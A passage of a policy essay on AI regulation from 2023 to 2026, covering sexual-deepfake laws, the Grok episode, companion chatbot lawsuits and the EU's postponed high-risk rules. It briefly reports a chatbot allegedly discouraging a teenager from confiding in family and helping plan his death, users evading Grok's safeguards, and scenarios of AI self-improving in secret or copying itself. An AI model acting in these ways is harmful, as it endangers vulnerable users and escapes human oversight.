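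Some of the people who disagree most about AI have tried to write down what they agree on. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and human extinction is one possible ending. The same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than with a separate species or a superintelligence.

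That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Two months later, they joined several of its writers in publishing an essay on their common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides accepted that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. They agreed that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should be transparent and audited, and that governments need more staff and expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company let AI rapidly improve itself in secret.

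This is close to what Stix and Maas proposed in 2021, and it has the same weakness as their list. It doesn't specify what an auditor should look for or what should happen after a bad result. The two sides would probably disagree on these points. Kokotajlo's side might want a failed audit to stop a company's training, while the other side would be more inclined to strengthen the defenses of whoever could be hurt.

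Measuring self-improvement is the best example of an agreement that has lasted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan promised that the research group they were founding would regularly test whether AI can do open-ended AI research. They take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want early warning if they are wrong. People who expect an intelligence explosion want the same tests so they can see it coming. A year after the joint essay, the two sides could still agree to run the same experiment for opposite reasons, though they might disagree about how to interpret the results.

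The 2026 essay sorts views of AI by whether people take seriously its potential and the human and organizational obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. The essay argues that some of the industry's fiercest critics do too, and that they want to slow AI down because they expect it to overcome every obstacle. Executives and critics thus share a theory but recommend opposite policies, so agreement on theory doesn't guarantee agreement on cases.

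Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them, for example by banning AI legal advice. The same objection could apply to Illinois's ban on AI therapy, because many people can't find or afford a human therapist. The ban's supporters could answer that a bad therapist does more damage than none. Both arguments are about cases, but each depends on a view of what institutions are for.

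In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and others, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on lines that AI must never cross, with real enforcement. The statement warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, manipulation of children and violations of human rights, so people with different fears could sign it.

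But it doesn't specify the red lines. Its organizers offered examples, such as AI in command of nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself without permission, but signatories did not have to endorse them. The signatories agreed on a principle more abstract than the toy ban, that some prohibitions should exist, and left governments to decide what to prohibit.

### What the polls can show

The public is less divided about AI than the argument over state laws suggests. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Republicans and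 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

The parties agree on these general questions about as well as they do on toys, so the pattern from medical ethics, agreement on cases and disagreement on principles, doesn't carry over neatly to polls. One reason is that respondents can agree without committing to much. Gallup's wording combines safety with data security, so a person worried about stolen passwords and a person worried about runaway machines would give the same answer. The only sacrifice it mentions is speed.

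Partisan differences appear when a question names an institution. Pew also asked in 2025 whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans had at least some trust, compared with 36% of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, so the gap may reflect views of the president more than views of AI, and it could reverse after an election.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of nearly 1,400 adults, about three-quarters said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Both Blackburn and a supporter of Colorado's first law could have given that answer. The polls did not cover the question that divided the legislators, which was whether it is wrong for software to reject more women than men when no one intended it.

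## 2023 to 2026: two test cases, sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots

Hardly anyone in politics defends software that makes fake nude pictures of a classmate. In the fall of 2023, girls at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, learned that classmates had used AI to make such pictures from ordinary photos. Two of the girls, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, lobbied Congress, and a federal law followed in less than two years. Companion chatbots have alarmed people just as much, but legislators and courts have found it much harder to decide what kind of product they are.

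### The Take It Down Act

Ted Cruz, who later tried to restrain state AI laws, wrote the Take It Down Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, the House followed in April by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, call the result a "resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation".

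The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or computer-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Platforms that host users' posts had a year to set up a way for people to report these images. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove a reported image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC enforces these platform requirements and has already sent warning letters, Inside Privacy reports.

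Congress avoided two hard questions in drafting the law. The same rule covers stolen photographs and fake ones, so Congress didn't have to define AI or explain what makes a deepfake worse than a stolen photograph. The law applies only to people who publish the images and platforms that host them, so Congress didn't have to decide what duties the software's makers have.

People support laws against these images for different reasons. When enforcement began, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, stressed protecting children from "digital exploitation and extortion" (FTC 2026). In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) presents its measures as protecting women and girls. Minnesota once defended a law on private sexual images mainly as a way to protect privacy. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which also backed the Take It Down Act, used to be called Morality in Media and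 campaigns against all pornography, including what consenting adults make.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that has long helped victims, supported making publication a crime but opposed the 48-hour rule. It feared that people would file false reports to get lawful images taken down, because the Act has few safeguards against this and gives platforms little time to check.

### The Grok episode

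Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter a photo with a short written request. People were soon asking Grok to undress strangers, and the resulting images appeared publicly on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, sampled Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. That goes further than the estimate, since a sexualized picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition, but it would be a serious failure if even a small fraction of them did.

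Regulators responded mostly with laws they already had. Ofcom opened an investigation in January that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the case was still open in early December. X limited the feature in January, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation still found explicit images on the service in June.

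The Digital Services Act already required X, as a very large platform, to assess risks of this kind each year and reduce them. Vergnolle, who studies technology law, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X had in effect decided for itself that its duty did not cover the chatbot. Vergnolle therefore asks whether the EU needed another ban or only had to enforce its existing rules.

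### The EU's two new prohibitions

Spain proposed adding a prohibition on sexual deepfakes to the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records other governments' responses from early 2026. Belgium and Ireland supported the idea, though Ireland wanted careful drafting. Slovenia also backed it but warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland opposed adding prohibitions to the amending bill because that might delay the rest of it, not because it doubted that the images do harm.

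The bans became law in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed and simplified other parts of the Act. They have applied since December 2. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Most of the Take It Down Act's supporters would accept the reasons in the recitals, which describe the images as sexual violence, "in particular" against women, and mention dignity, private life, lasting psychological harm and the rights of the child.

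The legislators used two tests to define which tools they were banning. A company may not sell a system if making this material is its intended purpose, as with an app advertised as a way to undress people. It also may not sell a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, as with a general image model that anyone can get to produce them. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them.

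A user breaks the law only if they use the tool in order to make the material, so an accidental image doesn't count. The ban on intimate images also leaves out cartoons, medical simulations and try-on apps that expose nothing or have the person's consent. It allows changing the background of an existing nude photo, but not making the photo more explicit.

Fines under the EU ban on AI "nudify" apps can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). The Commission is still working out what the second test means. The public can comment on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll, 2026, *EU förbjuder AI-appar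 som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*).

For AI built into a very large platform, officials are supposed to start from the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. In Grok's case, X's assessments contained nothing for them to start from, though the AI Office can also investigate on its own.

### Who answers for the image model

Minnesota tried to regulate the toolmakers without adopting the EU's qualifications. Its law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that the original did not. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), and companies that break it face penalties of up to $500,000.

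xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. As Fortune (2026) reports, it complained that the law has no exception for companies that try in good faith to prevent the images, applies even when the person depicted consents, and defines "intimate part" so broadly that it includes body parts people routinely show in public. Keith Ellison, the attorney general, replied that there are many worthy debates to have about AI policy and "This is not one of them."

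Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, thinks people should shun these apps and their users, but he finds the law far too broad. Minnesota already had a statute against spreading private sexual images, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2020. The court relied heavily on the statute's limits. It applied only when the offender acted intentionally and the person depicted had not consented, and it made exceptions for uses such as medicine, journalism and art. Masnick complains that legislators ignored this model when they wrote the new law.

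The courts have not settled the argument. In September a federal judge declined to block Minnesota's law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that on October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. The law had already had some effect, since Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

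| | Take It Down Act | Minnesota | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Publishers and platforms | Anyone who lets users make the images | Toolmakers, and users who intend the images |
| A general image model with good safeguards | Not covered | Covered, xAI argues | Allowed |
| The person depicted consents | Allowed | Forbidden, xAI argues | Allowed |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | On hold | In force |

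The supporters' different reasons start to matter in the row on consent. If the wrong is a violation of privacy or dignity, consent removes it. Someone who objects to pornography as such has no reason to want an exception for consent. A supporter who mainly wants to protect children may also prefer to leave it out, because they may think an app can't reliably tell whether anyone consented. All of them could vote for a bill that called the images intolerable, but a court will ask which of these harms the state is preventing, as with California's election deepfake laws.

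xAI and Minnesota also disagree about who is to blame. xAI blames its users and has begun suing some for evading Grok's controls, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota argues that a state may act against the tools as well. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports that the US Justice Department seized the sites in June. By September the department was backing xAI against Minnesota, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*. These two positions are consistent if the wrong lies in publishing the images, but hard to reconcile if a company also does wrong by giving millions of people the means to make them.

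### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She argued, among other things, that the app was defectively designed and that some of its characters posed as therapists.

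The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to accept that at such an early stage, and let most of the case continue. She allowed the product liability claims insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to make for a chatbot, because its design consists largely of what it tends to say. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no higher court will rule on that distinction in these cases.

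The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it became his confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his death. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Like xAI, it also argued that the user had broken its rules, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards to discuss self-harm. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI were filed in California courts that month.

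Character.AI sold companionship, while ChatGPT was a general assistant that some people used as a companion, and this difference matters for regulation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that came to more than a million people a week.

### Five answers to what a companion chatbot is

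Families treat the chatbot as a defective product. Officials have treated it in at least four other ways, depending on the powers they had.

The Federal Trade Commission treated companion chatbots as consumer products that might mislead or harm children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test the chatbots for harm to minors, what they tell parents and how they make money from users' attention. It used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Kentucky's Republican attorney general went further and sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law.

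The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a chatbot that treats depression a medical device. In November 2025, its outside advisers on digital health considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. They also discussed how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription, or if it treated children. At the time, the FDA had not authorized any mental health device based on generative AI. It cannot regulate the products people were actually confiding in, as long as their makers claim no medical purpose.

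Illinois applied the rules for a licensed profession when it banned AI therapy in 2025. The ban doesn't cover peer support, religious counseling, or self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so a company can avoid the ban by not calling its product therapy.

California created a new category, the companion chatbot, in SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, later wrote the toy ban. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations. The chatbot's operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line, and must publish that procedure. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by violations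 can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so a maker can't escape it by calling its product an assistant. Chatbots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help are exempt, but a general assistant that millions of people also talk to about their lives would be hard to fit within this exemption. Agreement went no further than these duties. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a ban for teenagers. The 2026 toy ban, which he approved, covers only chatbots inside toys.

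Europe has no companion chatbot law, so Italy's data protection authority used privacy law when it fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to check users' ages. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are machines. The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting a person's age also apply to chatbots, but only if the harm is significant. European families will soon find it easier to bring cases like Garcia's, because a revised EU directive on defective products expressly covers software and medically recognized psychological harm for products sold after December 9, 2026.

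### One assistant, four uses

Suppose a company sells a general assistant by subscription and describes it as a tool for writing and research. Four customers use it for other things. A patient with chest pain asks whether to go to the hospital, a lonely man talks to it every night, an employer has it rank job applicants, and a lender has it write a letter refusing a loan.

| Use | United States | European Union | Where no specific rule applies |
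|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | A company that sells the assistant to patients for this needs FDA clearance | The same company needs an outside assessment | The patient asks the general assistant directly |
| Emotional support | The maker, under laws like California's | The maker must disclose that it is AI | States without such a law; no suicide procedure in the AI Act |
| Ranking applicants | The employer, under discrimination law | The employer, with a provider's duties from December 2027 | The maker, unless it sells the assistant for hiring |
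| Writing a credit refusal | The lender must give its true reasons | The lender must tell the applicant about automated assessment | The drafting itself |

For triage, US and EU regulation both start from what the seller claims the product does. If a startup builds a symptom checker on the assistant and offers it to patients, the startup is the manufacturer of a medical device and needs FDA clearance or approval before selling it in the US. Software that advises doctors can be exempt if they can review the basis for its advice, because in 2016 Congress excluded most such tools from the definition of a device. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis generally needs an assessment by an outside body. That requirement also makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act, with duties that begin in August 2028. The Act also lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. Under the 2026 amendments,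 a company whose product falls into both categories must follow the medical device procedure.

A patient who types "my chest hurts" into an ordinary assistant gets none of this. The maker claimed no medical purpose, so neither the American nor the European system treats the assistant as a device. But officials in both look at advertising as well as the label, and a commercial that shows the assistant sending a grateful man to the hospital could outweigh a disclaimer in small print.

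If the lonely man lives in California, SB 243 applies to the assistant's maker. He has told nobody that the assistant is his companion, but the law depends only on whether it can serve as one. The Illinois therapy ban probably wouldn't apply, since the maker offers no therapy. In the EU, the maker has to make clear to him that he is talking to a machine, and if its model is among the most capable, it also has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation on a large scale. That assessment concerns the public as a whole and wouldn't require the maker to notice that one man had stopped seeing his friends.

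Hiring works differently in the US, because discrimination law applies to the employer's decision, not to the tool. If the assistant's ranking turns away far more women than men and has little to do with the job, rejected applicants can sue, whatever the maker said the assistant was for. The claim against Workday could make vendors liable too, but Workday sells software for hiring, and the seller of a general assistant is a much less likely defendant. New York City might require a bias audit if the ranking substantially assists the employer's judgment.

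In the EU, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet a provider's duties from December 2027. The 2026 amendments specify the help it can expect from the original maker: technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A maker that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses still doesn't have to provide any of this. Until December 2027, the employer is liable only under older laws on discrimination and data protection.

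Even the credit letter, which looks like the most harmless of the four uses, can cause a lender to break the law. Suppose the lender's scoring model refused an applicant for having too much debt, but the assistant, when asked to write a polite letter, gives a plausible but false reason, a short credit history. In the US, the lender has broken its duty to give the actual reasons, even though a person made the decision properly and the AI only wrote it up. In the EU, the high-risk list covers assessing whether someone is creditworthy, but not writing a letter. EU consumer credit rules that member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, require the lender to tell a rejected applicant if the assessment was automated and, on request, to explain it and have a person review it.

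The classification can change during a conversation even though the software stays the same. If the loan officer pastes in the applicant's file and asks whether the lender should refuse, the assistant is assessing creditworthiness. A European lender that works this way would take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system. An American lender would have to state the reasons that led to the refusal, and a language model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate.

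Intended purpose decides most of these cases, but laws differ on whose purpose counts. For medical devices it is the seller's, as shown by its label and advertising. Under the AI Act it is the maker's, unless a business puts the system to a listed use, in which case it is the business's. American hiring and credit laws apply to what the employer or lender did, whatever the tool was for. California's companion law and the EU's second test for deepfake tools depend on what a system can do, or can foreseeably be made to do, so they cover even a maker that has declared no purpose. Legislators could define a triage tool the same way. They would then have to say how good a general assistant's medical advice must be, since people will ask for it anyway and refusing to answer could also lead to a patient's death.

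## 2025 to 2026: the EU postpones its high-risk rules

The AI Act's requirements for hiring tools, credit scoring and the other uses on its high-risk list were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends several others at once, came into force and postponed them by 16 months. It removed nothing from the list and added the bans on sexual deepfakes. The agreement on which uses need rules therefore survived, but companies that sell these systems still don't have to do most of what the Act requires for them.

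### Why the rules were not ready

The 2024 Act requires a hiring tool to be "appropriately" accurate and relies on harmonized standards to explain what that means. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The original timetable was optimistic because the request went out seven months before Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act, so the engineers started work without knowing exactly which requirements they were explaining.

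The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers a provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for governing, documenting and controlling an AI system throughout its life. It took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As of late October, the standards bodies were still working on the rest, including standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A company that sells a hiring tool can follow a standard for organizing its compliance work, but there isn't one yet for how accurate the tool has to be or how much bias is too much.

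National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025), who worked on the Act for Parliament, considers this a more serious problem than the late standards. Standards are voluntary, since a provider can show compliance in other ways, but nobody can enforce the rules in a country without an authority. In February 2026, *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, described several member states as still setting up their authorities. The Commission also missed its February deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

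The Commission proposed the omnibus on November 19, 2025. Caroli thought a bill that changed only the date might pass in a couple of months. By putting the delay in a larger bill, the Commission risked having the old rules apply for a few months before the new law replaced them. Negotiators failed to agree in April (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and reached a deal on May 7 after nine hours of talks. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, instead of the usual 20.

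### New dates and lighter duties

The European Union's published text gives these new dates. The law firm Cooley sets them beside the old ones:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Each country must have a "sandbox" where companies test AI under official supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
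| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The Commission had wanted movable dates for the high-risk rules. The rules would have applied to listed uses six months after it confirmed that standards or similar help was available, and to products 12 months after, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. Caroli objected that a company would then do its best to delay the standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, shows that industry was divided. The small-business association SMEunited wanted dates tied to the standards, while CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, wanted fixed ones. The legislators chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless Parliament and the Council postpone them again.

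Small and medium-sized businesses that aren't tied to a larger group may now run a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest firms could do before. "Small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, get shorter technical documentation and a lower ceiling on most fines. Caroli estimates that this raises the share of EU companies with special treatment from about 98% to a little over 99%, and notes that none of them is fully exempt from the requirements.

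The Commission expected much larger savings from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. It estimated that this would save about €223 million a year, out of the €430 million that the whole bill could save. The legislators kept a weaker duty, which requires companies to take steps to help their staff learn but not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

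The omnibus also gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a startup built on the same model. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and most policing and banking, even when one company made both the system and the model. The Office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, question its staff and examine its data. The legislators required "adequate resources" for this work but left the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

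### Moving some rules back to product law

Makers of products that already need safety approval complained that they would face two overlapping sets of rules. In March 2026 several business organizations asked the legislators to handle AI through the existing law for each type of product. The legislators agreed to do this for machinery. The Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2, 2028.

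The Act still applies to medical devices, toys, elevators and other products, but by August 2, 2027 the Commission must identify any requirements it can relax because product law already gives equal or better protection. Parliament or the Council can block its decisions. This arrangement moves the EU a little closer to the American practice of regulating AI sector by sector, although the rules for machinery must offer protection consistent with the Act's. The Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that changes to the medical device law could leave the Act's safeguards without effect for those devices.

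The legislators also rewrote the definition of "safety component", which researchers had struggled to apply when classifying real products. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only performance or convenience doesn't count.

An elevator company might use software to predict when parts will wear out. If the software only helps schedule repairs more cheaply, it falls outside the definition. But if mechanics rely on its warnings instead of inspecting the brakes, a missed warning could injure someone, so the software meets the definition. The new text helps with many easy cases, but here the maker still has to decide how direct the danger must be.

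### Whether the delay weakens protection

The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the changes make the Act easier for businesses to apply while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. This is mostly accurate about the content of the rules, since a hiring tool first sold in 2028 will have to meet nearly the same requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy that legislators agreed on in 2024.

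But it is not true for everyone who applies for a job or a loan in the meantime. When the Commission announced its plan, the nonprofit Finance Watch warned that biased models could turn people down for loans without their knowledge, according to Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. The EU's new consumer credit rules on automated assessments address part of this objection, but they don't require the lender's supplier to test the model for bias.

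The delay may let some systems avoid the high-risk rules permanently. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. According to Recital 39 of the omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later sales of the same model. The delay gives companies 16 more months to make that first sale. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports the concern that some of the most sensitive applications could remain outside the Act for good.

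The exemption ends on August 2, 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, even if nobody has changed them. This covers asylum, policing and most welfare decisions. Systems used by private employers, banks and insurers have no final date. Their suppliers update software often, and a significant update would end the exemption, but a company has some room to argue that its own updates are not significant.

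Critics of the proposal won some changes. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Consumer groups, data protection authorities and civil society organizations opposed this because officials and the public would struggle to find out who was claiming the exemption. The legislators kept the requirement and cut the registration form from nine items to seven.

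Critics of the final deal saw Europe giving in to large technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the omnibus failed for nearly the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo considers the Act too demanding and too complicated, and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo argues that a standard meant for every sector may work in health care but be close to meaningless in education. There are also too few inspection bodies qualified under several EU laws at once. Postponing the deadline solves neither problem, and Raposo thinks the uncertainty favors companies that can afford more lawyers.

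Raposo gives too little weight to the changes for machinery and safety components, which did change the law's substance. But DIGITALEUROPE also thought a delay would miss the core issue unless legislators made deeper changes, and wanted the extra time used for real simplification. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, wants that time used to make the Act work for people without large resources. They can all accept that the rules were not workable in August 2026 while disagreeing about what would make them work, so the agreement behind the delay is quite shallow.

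Caroli argued that another problem with waiting is that rules designed in 2021 may fit poorly by the time they apply, since politicians often say that AI moves too fast for regulators. The omnibus mentions AI agents only as a category of technology in which inspection bodies can apply for approval.

### How the new bans passed in the same law

The bans on sexual deepfakes were the part of the omnibus that people with opposing views of the Act could praise. Raposo calls the ban on intimate images "a good rule", and The Good Lobby thinks it shows what effective regulation can look like. Both give the same low-level reason, that legislators found a specific problem and acted on it.

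The votes are a poor measure of support for either the delay or the bans, because members of Parliament voted on both together. In March, Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The final deal passed by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that most of the Left group voted against it, while most members of the right-wing Patriots and the conservative ECR group abstained, as did 57 of the 73 French members who took part. Three-quarters of the Greens voted in favor. A Green who disliked the delay could still want the bans, and by June any member had to consider that rejecting the deal might bring unfinished rules into force within weeks.

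The bans were also incomplete, since the Commission was still consulting on which safeguards are adequate for a general image model when the ban began on December 2. The lack of guidance was a reason to postpone the rules for hiring tools but not for deepfake tools, partly because the central deepfake case is so clear. A company knows whether it is selling an app for undressing strangers, and nobody needs a technical standard to condemn it. Far more companies sell or use hiring software, and they have no equally clear case for judging how much lower a tool may score people with foreign accents before its bias becomes unacceptable.

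### Unsettled principles, capacity and lobbying

In 2024 the legislators agreed that hiring software needed rules, but not on how much error or unfairness to tolerate. They left that question to the standards committees, which still had not answered it two years later. In this account, the technical delay resulted from the legislators' unresolved disagreement.

The evidence for it is mostly indirect. The standard that arrived first covers management procedures, which a committee can write without deciding how much bias is acceptable. A common standard for accuracy would be much harder. The committee would have to decide how strict to be about grading software that wrongly fails a student and asylum software that wrongly rejects a refugee. The Act's two unranked aims, safety and fundamental rights, would not settle that.

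A dispute over personal data shows more directly how a conflict of principles can reappear as a technical matter. Caroli recalls that the Commission pressed until January 2024 for a broader legal basis for collecting sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to check for bias, and that Parliament resisted. Both could appeal to fundamental rights, the Commission to equal treatment and Parliament to privacy. The Commission revived the proposal in the omnibus and extended it to every kind of AI system. It described the bill's amendments as "technical in nature" and did no separate impact assessment. Caroli replied that some of them reopened delicate political bargains. The legislators allowed the wider use of sensitive data, but only where it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias.

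Other facts point to a lack of capacity. Several governments were late in appointing an authority, which doesn't require a theory of AI harm. Even the standard on management procedures, where there was less to argue about, took more than three years from the Commission's request. The Act also let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards were late, but the omnibus lists these too as not available in time.

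Lobbying probably affected how the EU responded to the shortage. Business groups asked for more time, and nonprofits argued that the rules should start as planned. Company representatives also sit on the standards committees, and their employers gain from a delay, but there is no good evidence that they slowed the work. The committees had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed to link the rules to the standards, so that proposal can't have made the committees late.

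A lack of capacity therefore best explains the missed deadlines of 2025, and lobbying helps explain why the EU responded with a long postponement and lighter duties. Unsettled principles matter more in explaining why some standards are still missing. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models finished much faster than the standards committees, partly because they let each company propose its own limit on acceptable risk. If the committees did the same, companies would in effect decide what the law requires, because those that follow a harmonized standard are presumed to comply with the law.

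The remaining standards will help to show which explanation is better. If they set limits on error and bias before December 2027, the committees mainly needed more time. If they only require companies to choose a limit and document their reasons, national inspectors and courts will have to decide how much bias is too much for each hiring tool.

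## 2023 to 2026: the US turns to rules for frontier models

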